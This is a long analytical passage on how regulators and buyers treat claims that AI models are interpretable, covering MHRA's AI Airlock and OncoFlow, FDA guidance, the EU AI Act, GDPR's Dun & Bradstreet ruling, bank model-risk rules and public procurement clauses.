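FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published joint transparency principles for machine learning devices in 2024. As MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* summarises them, developers should consider who needs information and why, what to disclose, and where, when and how to present it. This information includes a model's logic only where it is available, so the principles accommodate devices whose developers cannot explain individual outputs.

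In January 2025, FDA published draft guidance on marketing submissions for AI-enabled devices. FDA asked developers to describe the model, its inputs and outputs and the data behind it, and to report performance, including in relevant groups of patients. It did not ask them to choose a readable model, but it warned that explanation tools and visualisations can mislead people if developers have not validated them with the intended users. Requiring validation is a better standard than requiring disclosure alone, because it applies to the explanation as well as the prediction. Draft guidance is not binding, and a developer should check whether FDA has since issued a final version with different wording.

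Some device types also have special controls, which are conditions that every product of that type must meet. For software that flags urgent scans for radiologists, FDA requires a detailed description of the algorithm's inputs, outputs, main components and limitations, along with performance testing. A developer can describe a neural network this way without being able to say why it flagged a particular scan. The description helps a reviewer judge whether the testing was appropriate, but it is not evidence that the model is interpretable.

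### The AI Airlock and OncoFlow

British device law does not address the claim. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) notes that the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 do not consider explainability, transparency or interpretability. Many devices already in use, including some in high-risk settings, are not fully explainable. BS/AAMI 34971, a technical standard on managing the risks of machine learning devices, does define explainability, according to MHRA, as presenting the important factors behind a decision in a way that people can understand. If a system is too opaque for this, the manufacturer should justify choosing it and reduce the resulting risks.

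MHRA set up the AI Airlock to work out what it should ask for. In this regulatory sandbox, developers test products alongside the regulator. The pilot ran from May 2024 to March 2025 and received 40 applications, and four companies completed it. One was OncoFlow, whose software prepares cancer cases for meetings where specialists agree on treatment. MHRA presented OncoFlow's project as a study of the trade-off between explainability and clinical performance.

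OncoFlow uses two models in sequence. The first extracts facts such as tumour size and lymph node status from pathology and radiology reports, and the second matches those facts to treatment guidelines. A mistake by the first model can lead the second to give a wrong recommendation with a sensible justification, which could mislead anyone relying on the explanation. OncoFlow reports a milder version of this problem when documents disagreed. For example, when a radiology report suggested that the cancer had spread but the pathology report did not confirm it, the first model sometimes gave an unclear result. When a fact such as tumour grade was missing, the model wrote "Not Reported" instead of guessing.

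The team expected simpler methods to be easier to explain and large language models to perform better. They compared hand-written text rules, language models and a hybrid of the two on 9,000 pathology reports and 3,000 radiology reports from Barts Health NHS Trust. The rules worked well for dates and numbers but could not relate findings across reports written in different styles. The best language-model configuration extracted the relevant information with up to 90% accuracy. The rules also failed at the second task, but a language model that first retrieved passages from the guidelines found the relevant European and British guidance with 92% accuracy and matched drug-treatment protocols with 100% accuracy.

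These results do not fit well with a point in MHRA's workshop report, which calls it a myth that interpretability must reduce accuracy. They are easier to reconcile with Rudin, who makes the same argument about data with meaningful inputs. Free-text hospital reports need a good deal of processing before they provide such inputs.

OncoFlow planned to assess how well people could trace decisions and understand the explanations. However, MHRA reports comparable scores only for the competing methods' accuracy, not for their explainability. Readers therefore can't tell how much explainability the company gave up for the accuracy it gained by moving from rules to language models.

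### Three kinds of explanation

OncoFlow tried three ways of explaining its software. The first, an explainability statement, is a plain-language document that describes what the product does, its risks and the AI it uses. The second, model reasoning, sets out the steps from a patient's records to a recommendation. The third uses quantitative methods (SHAP, a variant called SHAP-IQ, and LIME) to rank inputs by their influence on the output. SHAP and SHAP-IQ ranked two inputs as most influential: the spread of the cancer to distant organs and the tumour's status for HER2, a marker that guides drug treatment.

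Clinicians judged whether the information in the outputs was meaningful and trustworthy, and 16 clinicians answered a survey about what they wanted from explanations. MHRA gives the results as percentages, which correspond to the following numbers of people.

| Clinicians' answers | Number out of 16 |
| --- | --- |
| Understanding the AI's reasoning is "extremely important" | 12 |
| Want a full breakdown of the data and the algorithm's logic | 7 |
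| Prefer step-by-step reasoning | 6 |
| Satisfied with a brief summary | 3 |
| Value knowing how the model weighted clinical features | 15 |
| Want detailed explanations of uncertainty or limitations | 9 |
| Prefer a simple flag on uncertain outputs | 7 |

The survey answer on weighting confirms demand for the information that tools like SHAP and LIME are meant to provide. MHRA concludes that it confirms the relevance of the tools themselves, but a doctor who wants to know how the model weighted each feature has good reason to reject a method that gets the weights wrong, and MHRA describes no test of whether SHAP or LIME got them right. Because the survey asked about preferences, it also cannot show whether the explanations helped anyone catch an error.

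Some experts at a March 2025 workshop had similar doubts. According to MHRA, they objected that SHAP and LIME rely on underlying models that themselves need explaining, and they worried that the factors these methods identify might not match clinical reasoning. They suggested comparing several methods and checking whether clinicians found the results plausible. Both checks take little effort and are worth doing, but neither establishes that an explanation is faithful to the model. Two methods can share a flaw, and a faithful explanation may seem implausible to clinicians because the model reached its answer in an implausible way.

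The evidence for model reasoning is weaker. MHRA reports a significant benefit from making the language model explain its steps, because this made potential errors easier to trace, but it gives no measurement. The steps are text the model writes, and they may not describe how it reached its answer. Workshop participants still thought the steps were a useful starting point for discussion. They also wanted the software to show what it had left out, since a medical record may not contain a patient's preferences or social circumstances.

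OncoFlow's most useful explanation may be its quotations from the guidelines. Even though the language model is opaque, a doctor can open the guideline, find the passage and decide whether it applies, much as in FDA's kidney disease example. This check does not catch every error, because the software may miss the most relevant passage or draw a bad conclusion from the right one. The team measured a hallucination rate of 3.4% and found that the model could make confident but unsupported suggestions when the guidelines contained little relevant advice, as with rare tumours. OncoFlow therefore flagged uncertain outputs for human review.

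A buyer should not treat participation in the Airlock as approval. The purpose was to explore regulatory problems, so MHRA did not review the companies' technical files or see their test datasets, and it describes its workshop findings as exploratory. Its main recommendation on explainability was that future guidance should encourage explanations suited to the clinical question, the risk and the time available. In a separate test of another product, SmartGuideline, the agency found no definite threshold for how much explainability a clinician needs to trust a system. The pilot therefore produced no explainability standard that a vendor could claim to exceed.

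### What the second phase and the National Commission added

A second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) identifies four purposes for explanations of AI diagnostic tests: safe clinical use, regulatory assessment, scientific validity and auditability. A regulator may need to know which features a model uses and how its developer controls its behaviour, while a clinician may need to know why the model produced a particular result and when to override it.

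Panakeia's PANProfiler Colorectal, which analyses tissue slides, offered a more concrete explanation than OncoFlow's rankings. It reports measurements of the tissue and tumour alongside its diagnostic output. MHRA rightly considers this more verifiable than a heatmap, because a pathologist can measure the proportion of tumour and check the software's figure. But a correct measurement does not show that the model used it to reach the diagnosis. Panakeia could test whether it did by comparing slides that differ in tissue composition but are otherwise as similar as possible, and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

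The second phase also raised doubts about how long human review remains effective. TORTUS, a system that writes clinical notes from spoken consultations, achieved a precision of 0.989 in real use. Workshop participants said that users may check a product less carefully as they come to trust it. MHRA concludes that human oversight can weaken over a device's life and that manufacturers should monitor that oversight. Weaker oversight is also a problem for the American exemption, which depends on clinicians not relying primarily on the software. A usability test before launch cannot show that clinicians will still be reviewing the software's recommendations a year later.

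British regulators also rely partly on developers' own descriptions. Members of the Airlock's expert committee noted that nobody verifies the statement of intended purpose for Class I devices, the lowest-risk category, before they enter the market. The software may not match the statement. In the TORTUS study, MHRA found signs of output outside the intended purpose in about 39% of real-world notes without active guardrails, and in 20% with them. The agency is considering whether to publish intended purpose statements, which would at least let buyers compare them with the product.

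Only one of the 31 recommendations in the second report mentions explainability. In it, MHRA recommends that manufacturers of AI diagnostic tests design their explanations in close collaboration with clinical users. This should make explanations easier to use, but users cannot tell from an explanation alone whether it is faithful to the model's computation, and MHRA does not recommend a test for this in the report.

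MHRA had also launched a National Commission in September 2025 to advise on a new framework for AI in healthcare. Respondents to the Commission's call for evidence raised transparency and explainability, according to *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026), by the health technology news site HTN. The Commission heard from more than 12,000 people in all. According to the government's announcement, *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, the public broadly supports AI in healthcare if safety standards are strong, people genuinely oversee the systems and patients can learn when and how their care involves AI.

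The final recommendations appeared on 10 September 2026 in MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). HTN reports that the recommendations on transparency include clearer information about AI in care pathways, user-centred design and transparency for device users. A vendor could provide all of this for an opaque model. MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) records that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. Acceptance commits the government to a direction but does not itself change the law, so a vendor cannot yet cite it as giving interpretability special status.

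### European device law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 generally places software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or above, which means that an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it. Software that shows its reasoning is not exempt, so the same rule applies to a breast-lesion score that any doctor can add up and a neural network for the same purpose. The possible harm from a wrong decision determines whether the software belongs in a higher class.

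The regulation requires software to be reliable and to perform as intended. Manufacturers must support their claims with clinical evidence, reduce the risk of user error, and tell users about the device's limitations and remaining risks. The regulation does not expressly require them to explain how a model reached an individual result, but an explanation becomes relevant if the manufacturer relies on it to control a risk. For example, if a manufacturer argues that doctors will catch false alarms because the software displays its reasons, the notified body can ask for evidence that doctors do catch them, whether the reasons come from a points table or from SHAP.

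In 2025, the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and AI Board issued joint guidance on the overlap between device law and the AI Act. Under this guidance, the Act's duties apply in addition to device law, and they include making high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output. A certificate under device law alone is therefore not evidence that a product meets the Act's requirements on interpretation. Manufacturers can document compliance with both laws in a single technical file.

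## Check what AI, data protection and financial rules require

An inherently interpretable model gets no easier route to market under the EU's AI Act, data protection law or bank supervision. These rules specify who has to understand what, and a vendor can often comply by combining an opaque model with a good explanation tool. The rules also differ in who checks compliance. A company that sells credit-scoring software in the EU may assess its own compliance with the AI Act, but a bank that wants to use such a model to calculate its capital requirements has to satisfy independent validators and a supervisor.

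### What deployers have to understand

The AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as deciding who can receive public benefits, filtering job applications and scoring people's creditworthiness. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the Act as amended in July 2026.

Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, the provider (usually the vendor) must design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. Interpreting an output is different from following the computation. Suppose a credit model gives an applicant a 13% risk of default. A loan officer needs to know whether default means missing one payment or three, over what period, and how accurate such estimates have been for similar borrowers. The officer couldn't learn any of this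 from a scorecard's complete table of points, but could learn it from good documentation, even if the model were a neural network.

The vendor must also supply instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". On this wording, Article 13 does not guarantee an explanation of every result.

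Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and interpret it correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". This covers both post-hoc tools such as SHAP and a table of points. Article 14 does not mention faithfulness, but someone who relies on an unfaithful explanation will probably misinterpret the output, and a regulator could ask for tests of faithfulness on that ground.

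Article 15 separately requires an appropriate level of accuracy, so an interpretable model that predicts badly still fails this requirement. Under Article 82, an authority can demand changes to a system that complies with the Act if it still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

Sales material can affect whether these duties apply, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's promotional statements. Plant and Guo wrote that their demonstration should increase confidence in a chatbot's ability to support hiring. A vendor that advertises in those terms will find it harder to argue later that it never intended the system for recruitment.

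### What belongs in the technical file

Before selling a high-risk system, the vendor must prepare the technical documentation listed in Annex IV. It includes the general logic of the system, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the relevance of the parameters, and any trade-offs the vendor made to comply. The vendor must also assess what technical measures deployers need to interpret the outputs.

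Annex IV's item on testing is the most useful for judging an interpretability claim. It calls for the metrics the vendor used to measure accuracy, robustness and compliance with the Act's other requirements, along with dated and signed test reports. A vendor that relies on its model's structure to comply with Article 13 should therefore have a signed report on interpretability as well as one on accuracy. For Steerling-8B, that report could include the entries missing from the claim sheet, such as the share of each output that named concepts explain in the version on sale.

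Annex IV does not name an interpretability test, so a vendor might describe only the model's architecture. A reviewer should ask which signed report supports the interpretability claim. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, but they still have to show that the system complies.

The vendor must keep the file available to national authorities for ten years. The Act does not give buyers a similar right to see it, so a buyer who wants the test reports has to ask for them in the contract.

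### Most vendors may assess themselves

For seven of the eight categories in Annex III of the EU AI Act, the vendor checks its own compliance without an outside body. It reviews its quality management system and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity under its sole responsibility and attaches the CE marking. A CE marking on credit-scoring or recruitment software therefore does not show that anyone else has examined the software's explanations.

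The exception is biometrics, which includes systems that recognise emotions. A vendor may assess its own biometric system only if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. AI in products such as medical devices follows the procedure in the law for that product. The European Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven categories, taking into account how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

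National market surveillance authorities can investigate a system once it is on the market. The financial supervisor is normally the authority for systems that banks or insurers use in their financial services. The Commission's AI Office supervises many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If Steerling-8B counts as a general-purpose model, the AI Office would probably supervise a recruitment product that Guide Labs built on it.

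Under Article 74, authorities can get full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data where they need it for their work. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted the alternatives or found them insufficient. The source code may not help much, because a neural network's code defines its layers but not what it learned in training. To test faithfulness, an authority needs the trained weights or at least a working copy of the model. Article 74 does not mention weights, but it does allow remote access by technical means, and authorities have further powers under general market surveillance law.

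Bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask for a test of a system when the documents do not provide enough information. An equality body might suspect that a concept labelled "sports" carries information about gender, as in the example from Madsen and colleagues. It could then ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test instead of relying on the vendor's description of the concept.

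### No standard sets a pass mark

A vendor that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, but only after the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, shows that the European standards on transparency and human oversight were still in development in July 2026.

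The same data sheet lists EN 18286, on quality management, as published, but in June a catalogue entry for CEN's *EN 18286* (2026) gave its status under the AI Act as "Not Harmonized". The European Commission expected the first harmonised standards in 2026 and planned to review them before publishing any references. EN 18286 also concerns how a company runs its development process, so following it would not show that a particular model is interpretable.

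The finished standards may not provide a threshold either. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3* (2026), a Serbian catalogue entry for the draft standard on oversight, describes requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector, so the standard is unlikely to specify how faithful an explanation of a mortgage refusal has to be. If the standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can adopt its own common specifications.

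In September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC jointly published TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability (ISO/IEC, 2025). The March 2025 draft defined an inherently interpretable model as one that holds its criteria and decision process "in an intelligible way in its structure or content". According to a note in the draft, a structure with millions of parameters does not usually qualify. The breast-lesion score easily meets this definition, but Steerling-8B as a whole does not.

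A vendor could follow the draft's terminology and still offer an unfaithful explanation, because an explanation can express either a rationale or a justification. ISO/IEC defined a rationale as the information on which a system based its decision, and a justification as information sufficient to reach that decision, whether or not the system used it. If a model rejects a loan because of the applicant's postcode, but her low income would also have been a sufficient ground, "low income" is a justification but not the rationale. A vendor that cites the ISO definition should say which of the two its product displays.

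The draft also defined "behavioural accuracy" as how closely the outcomes predicted from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. This resembles the agreement condition in the Guide Labs report, but the definition sets no minimum level of agreement. ISO/IEC presents the published specification, TS 6254, as a description of methods for achieving explainability, so following it is not the same as passing a test. If a vendor says it followed TS 6254, a reviewer should ask which evaluation it carried out and what the result was.

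### When the duties apply

Amendments to the EU AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), and postponed the high-risk duties. The requirements in Articles 13 to 15 and Annex IV now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

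The duties apply to systems already on the market before those dates only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A public body that buys a benefits system in December 2026 might therefore use it for more than three years before Article 13 becomes binding. It can ask the vendor to agree in the contract to comply sooner.

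Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on a high-risk system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the systems listed in Annex III, but only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

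The start date for Article 86 is less clear. The amended Act does not list it among the postponed provisions, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are postponed, so a deployer could argue that nobody can use the right to an explanation until December 2027. A court may have to decide. A cautious deployer would prepare now to give explanations.

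The deployer owes this explanation, even if only the vendor knows how the model works. A bank that refuses a loan might need to say that it considered the model's score alongside a loan officer's review, and that high existing debt was the main reason for the refusal. The bank could explain the first part without knowing how the model works, but for the second it needs reliable information from the vendor or from its own tests.

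### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the logic of a credit score

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The rule can also apply to a vendor that sells a score to a company that makes the final decision. In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score counts as such a decision if another company relies heavily on it in deciding whether to enter a contract, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains.

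Case C-203/22, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing inadequate. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment, but the company argued that trade secret protection meant it did not have to say more.

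Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". This explanation did not fit the outcome, although it sounds simple. The information she received indicated very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then accepted that the company had met its obligation, even though the company had provided nothing further.

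She took the matter to Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert. The expert said the company should give her her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company should also provide a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

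The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so that she could express her view and contest the decision. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The company had to explain the calculation even if it was complex.

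This limits what a vendor can gain from publishing its model. A table with five inputs and whole-number points might be concise enough for a customer to use, but an additive model with two hundred curves probably would not be. The vendor would still have to select and explain the parts that mattered to that customer.

The CJEU suggested it could be enough to tell the person affected how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that she would have qualified with €2,000 less debt. A vendor can find this out by changing the debt figure and rerunning the model, whether it is a neural network or a points score.

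The words "actually applied" mean that a plausible account of some other calculation is not enough. If Dun & Bradstreet's equal weighting did not produce the score behind the refusal, the company had to explain the difference. An unfaithful post-hoc explanation has the same defect, as does a prototype or concept label that misdescribes what the model used.

The CJEU held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled that a country cannot decide in advance how to balance access against secrecy. A vendor's claim of secrecy is therefore a reason for a reviewer to inspect the information confidentially rather than accept the vendor's explanation untested.

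### What a bank has to show about a vendor's model

Banks had to check purchased models long before the AI Act. The usual method is independent validation, in which people who did not develop the model examine whether it is sound and suits its purpose. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) set out this approach in SR 11-7, issued in 2011. Validation has three main parts: reviewing the model's design and assumptions, continuing to monitor it, and comparing its predictions with what happened.

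Under SR 11-7, a bank that buys a model should get evidence from the vendor of how it developed and tested the model and where the model may not work. The bank then has to validate its own use of the model. If the vendor withholds the code, the bank should rely more on testing how changes to the inputs affect the results and on comparing the results with those of other models. The bank also needs a plan in case the vendor stops supporting the model.

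An inherently interpretable model makes the first part of validation easier. A validator who can read the model's curves may notice that predicted default risk falls as debt rises, and ask why. She still needs data on actual defaults to check whether the predictions are accurate for the bank's customers. In October 2025, the OCC told community banks that they could adjust validation to their size and risks. Banks should check whether the agencies have since revised the 2011 guidance.

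The European Central Bank (ECB) comes closer to rewarding interpretability itself. Its guide to internal models, revised in July 2025, covers the models that large eurozone banks use, with permission, to calculate how much capital they need. The ECB expects machine learning models to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. A bank with a readable additive model would have less complexity to justify than one with a large neural network. But the bank still has to demonstrate the model's performance, and the supervisor still judges whether the explanation is adequate.

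Buying the model from a vendor does not reduce these duties. Under EU capital rules, a bank must satisfy its supervisor that it meets the documentation requirements for a rating model, even if the vendor refuses to reveal the model's method. Similarly, under EU insurance law, an insurer cannot justify an exemption from the requirements for internal models on the grounds that the model came from outside the company.

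Canada's bank and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers AI models, including those from vendors. Institutions have to keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each and arrange reviews that are independent of development. This work should be more thorough for riskier models. A readable model may help a bank complete the review, but a vendor's statement that its model is interpretable cannot replace the review.

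*Managing Explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), published by the Bank for International Settlements, argues that existing rules on model risk often assume explainability without mentioning it. Banks may struggle to comply when they use complex models, especially those from third parties, because post-hoc methods can be inaccurate or unstable. The paper suggests that supervisors could accept less explainability in return for better performance if the bank has adequate safeguards. For capital calculations, supervisors could restrict where banks use such models or limit how far the results can reduce the capital a bank must hold.

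This proposal is more convincing for some uses than others. A bank learns fairly quickly whether its fraud detector works, because customers report stolen cards within days or weeks. Mortgage defaults can take years to appear and depend on the state of the economy, so past accuracy is weaker evidence for a mortgage model, and a validator has more reason to want one whose assumptions she can inspect.

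### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can request them. The reasons must be the principal ones and must relate to factors that the scoring system actually used. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

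Even with a points score, the arithmetic does not determine which reasons are the principal ones, because the lender has to compare the applicant with other applicants. The official commentary offers two methods, one using applicants who just passed and the other using all applicants. The invented score below has a pass mark of 58.

| Factor | Rejected applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
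| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 20 | 22 | 2 | 24 | 4 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 15 | 25 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Age of oldest account | 10 | 12 | 2 | 22 | 12 |
| Total | 45 | 59 | 14 | 66 | 21 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, her main problem is how much of her credit limit she uses. Compared with all applicants, her main problem is the age of her oldest account. Both comparisons use the model's exact points, and the commentary permits both. The first reason is more useful to her because she can pay down a balance but can only wait for an account to age. A vendor that promises automatic refusal reasons should therefore state its comparison group and how it chose that group.

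Lenders with opaque models need another way to derive reasons for their decisions. FinRegLab, an American research organisation, and researchers at Stanford tested whether explanation tools could provide them. They applied tools from seven companies and open-source methods to credit models ranging from simple regressions to more complex machine learning. Using several tools on the same models let the researchers compare the tools. They checked how well the factors each tool selected related to the model's decisions.

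In the first results, from 2022, some tools reliably identified the important factors, even in complex models, but no tool was best for every model and task. The results also depended on how the user set up the tool and interpreted its output. This is evidence against the claim that only an inherently interpretable model can produce usable reasons for a refusal. Because the tools' performance varied, a bank should still test the vendor's tool on the model and applicants it will deal with.

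### The requirements compared

The table covers the binding rules and supervisory guidance discussed above.

| Rule | What must be understandable | To whom | Evidence named | Who verifies it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 (from December 2027 for Annex III uses) | The output, and the system's capabilities and limitations | Deployers and the people overseeing the system | Instructions for use, accuracy figures, technical file with signed test reports | The vendor itself for most Annex III uses, with market surveillance authorities able to investigate later |
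| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | The affected person | A clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer | A market surveillance authority can consider complaints |
| GDPR, as applied in C-203/22 | The procedure and principles actually applied to personal data | The person subject to the automated decision | A concise explanation, which may describe how different data would have changed the result | Data protection authority or court |
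| US model risk guidance, SR 11-7 | The model's design, assumptions and limitations | The bank's validators and managers | Vendor's development evidence and test results, the bank's own validation, monitoring | Independent validators, then bank supervisors |
| ECB guide to internal models | How the model works, and why its complexity is justified | The bank and the ECB | Validation, documentation and performance results | Independent validators, then the ECB |
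| Canada's Guideline E-23 (from May 2027) | The model's purpose, risks and limitations | The institution's reviewers and managers | Inventory, risk rating, independent review, monitoring | Independent reviewers, then the Canadian supervisor |
| US Regulation B | The principal reasons for refusing credit | The rejected applicant | Specific reasons based on factors actually scored | Federal agencies that supervise or enforce lending law |

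## Put access, evidence and remedies into a public contract

The contract is usually a public buyer's only way to get the model access and test results it needs to check a vendor's explanation. The AI Act lets authorities demand a vendor's technical file but gives buyers no such right. Procurement rules in the United States, the European Union, Britain and Canada differ widely in how far they fill this gap. Most require disclosure of information about a system, but none requires evidence that an explanation is faithful.

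### American rules for buying AI

The Office of Management and Budget, which sets policy for federal agencies, has issued two memoranda on AI, M-25-21 on how agencies use it and M-25-22 on how they buy it. The White House (2025) announced both in April 2025. Under M-25-22, contracts for AI of all kinds should let agencies monitor performance and risk, but the memorandum sets no standard for explanations. M-25-21 requires agencies to test high-impact systems before deployment. An agency that cannot get the code, model or data has to test some other way, such as by submitting queries and observing the outputs, or by sending test cases to the vendor, though if the vendor runs them itself, the agency has to trust the results.

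OMB's memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), covers only large language models and implements an executive order against ideological bias in them. Vendors have to supply an acceptable use policy, a model or system card (a document describing the model and its limits), guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies can ask for more, including evaluation results, but the executive order discourages them from requiring model weights. Crowell's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* gives 11 March 2026 as the deadline for agencies to revise their purchasing policies, and Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* lists the memorandum as in force.

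Hickok (2026) criticised M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The same weakness affects claims about interpretability. Guide Labs could put its coverage figure on a model card, and the agency would have no duty to find out what the figure includes.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy through, has gone further with clause 552.239-7001, which took effect on 19 October 2026. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that GSA adopted the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its own regulations, and that formal rulemaking will follow. The clause applies when an agency buys a product in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data. It would cover a chat service built on Steerling-8B, but not a points score, an additive model or a prototype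 network for images.

GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published in March, required contractors to document a system's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters" on request. In June, GSA invited public comments on a second draft in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). According to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the second draft exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties. It still required the model to be able to summarise its reasoning from input to output, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

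The final clause is more careful about the value of such a summary. For systems that carry out several steps, the contractor must summarise the recorded actions, the choice of model and the sources retrieved, to the extent that the system performs and records these functions. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) quotes the clause's warning that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". A vendor therefore cannot cite compliance with this requirement as evidence that its explanations are faithful.

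The right to test is more valuable. Agencies may run their own automated benchmarks on the system as deployed, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the necessary tools. Under the March draft, the government owned the benchmarks and did not have to reveal them. Secrecy helps because a vendor could otherwise tune its product to the test. Benchmarks normally measure outputs, so an agency could check whether rewording a prompt changes the answer as an explanation predicts, but it could not see what activated a concept unless the product displayed it.

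### Europe, Britain and Canada

The EU's model contractual clauses for AI include a duty to explain. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission updated them in March 2025. In the version for high-risk systems, the supplier must help the buyer explain individual results, at least by giving the main factors and the changes to the input that would have led to a different result. The supplier must also cooperate with audits. The clauses are voluntary and leave payment, intellectual property and liability to the main contract, so a buyer who adopts them must still specify what happens if an explanation is false.

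The British government's 2020 guidelines for AI procurement are advisory. They encourage buyers to make explainability and interpretability a design criterion but set no test for either. The Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, gives buyers more leverage on large contracts. For most contracts worth more than £5 million, buyers must set at least three performance indicators and publish the results at least once a year. One indicator could be the share of sampled decisions in which the displayed explanation reproduces the model's output.

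Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard applies to public bodies, not vendors. Central government departments must publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The record describes the tool's purpose, model and supplier. A department could fill in much of it from the vendor's brochure, so a published record does not show that anyone has tested the tool's explanations.

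Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has the strongest access right of the group. When a federal department uses proprietary software in a system that makes or supports administrative decisions, the government must keep the right to access and test the software, including every released version, if needed for an audit, investigation or court case. It must also be able to authorise outsiders to access and test the software, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. The directive separately requires departments to give people a meaningful explanation of decisions. The government amended it in June 2025 and gave existing systems a year to meet the new requirements.

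| Rule | Status | What someone must disclose | What the buyer may test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US M-25-22 | In force for federal agencies | Whatever the agency writes into the contract | Performance and risk during the contract |
| US M-26-04 | In force, for large language models only | Use policy, model or system card, user guidance | Nothing specific, though agencies may request evaluation results |
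| GSA clause | In force since 19 October 2026, for large language models only | Summary of recorded steps, sources and choice of model | The deployed system, with the government's own benchmarks |
| EU model clauses | Voluntary | Main factors behind a result, and changes that would alter it | Compliance, through an audit |
| UK procurement guidance | Advisory | Whatever the buyer specifies | Whatever the buyer specifies |
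| UK transparency standard | Mandatory for central government, as policy | Public description of the tool | Nothing |
| Canada's directive | In force for federal departments | Explanation to the person affected | Proprietary software, with outside reviewers if necessary |

### How a false explanation survives remote testing

Le Merrer and Trédan (2020), in *Remote Explainability Faces the Bouncer Problem*, argue that a person who sees only a decision and its explanation cannot tell whether the explanation is true. They compare this to a nightclub bouncer who turns a customer away because of who the customer is, but blames the dress code. The customer can confirm that his shoes break the dress code, but not that this is why he was turned away.

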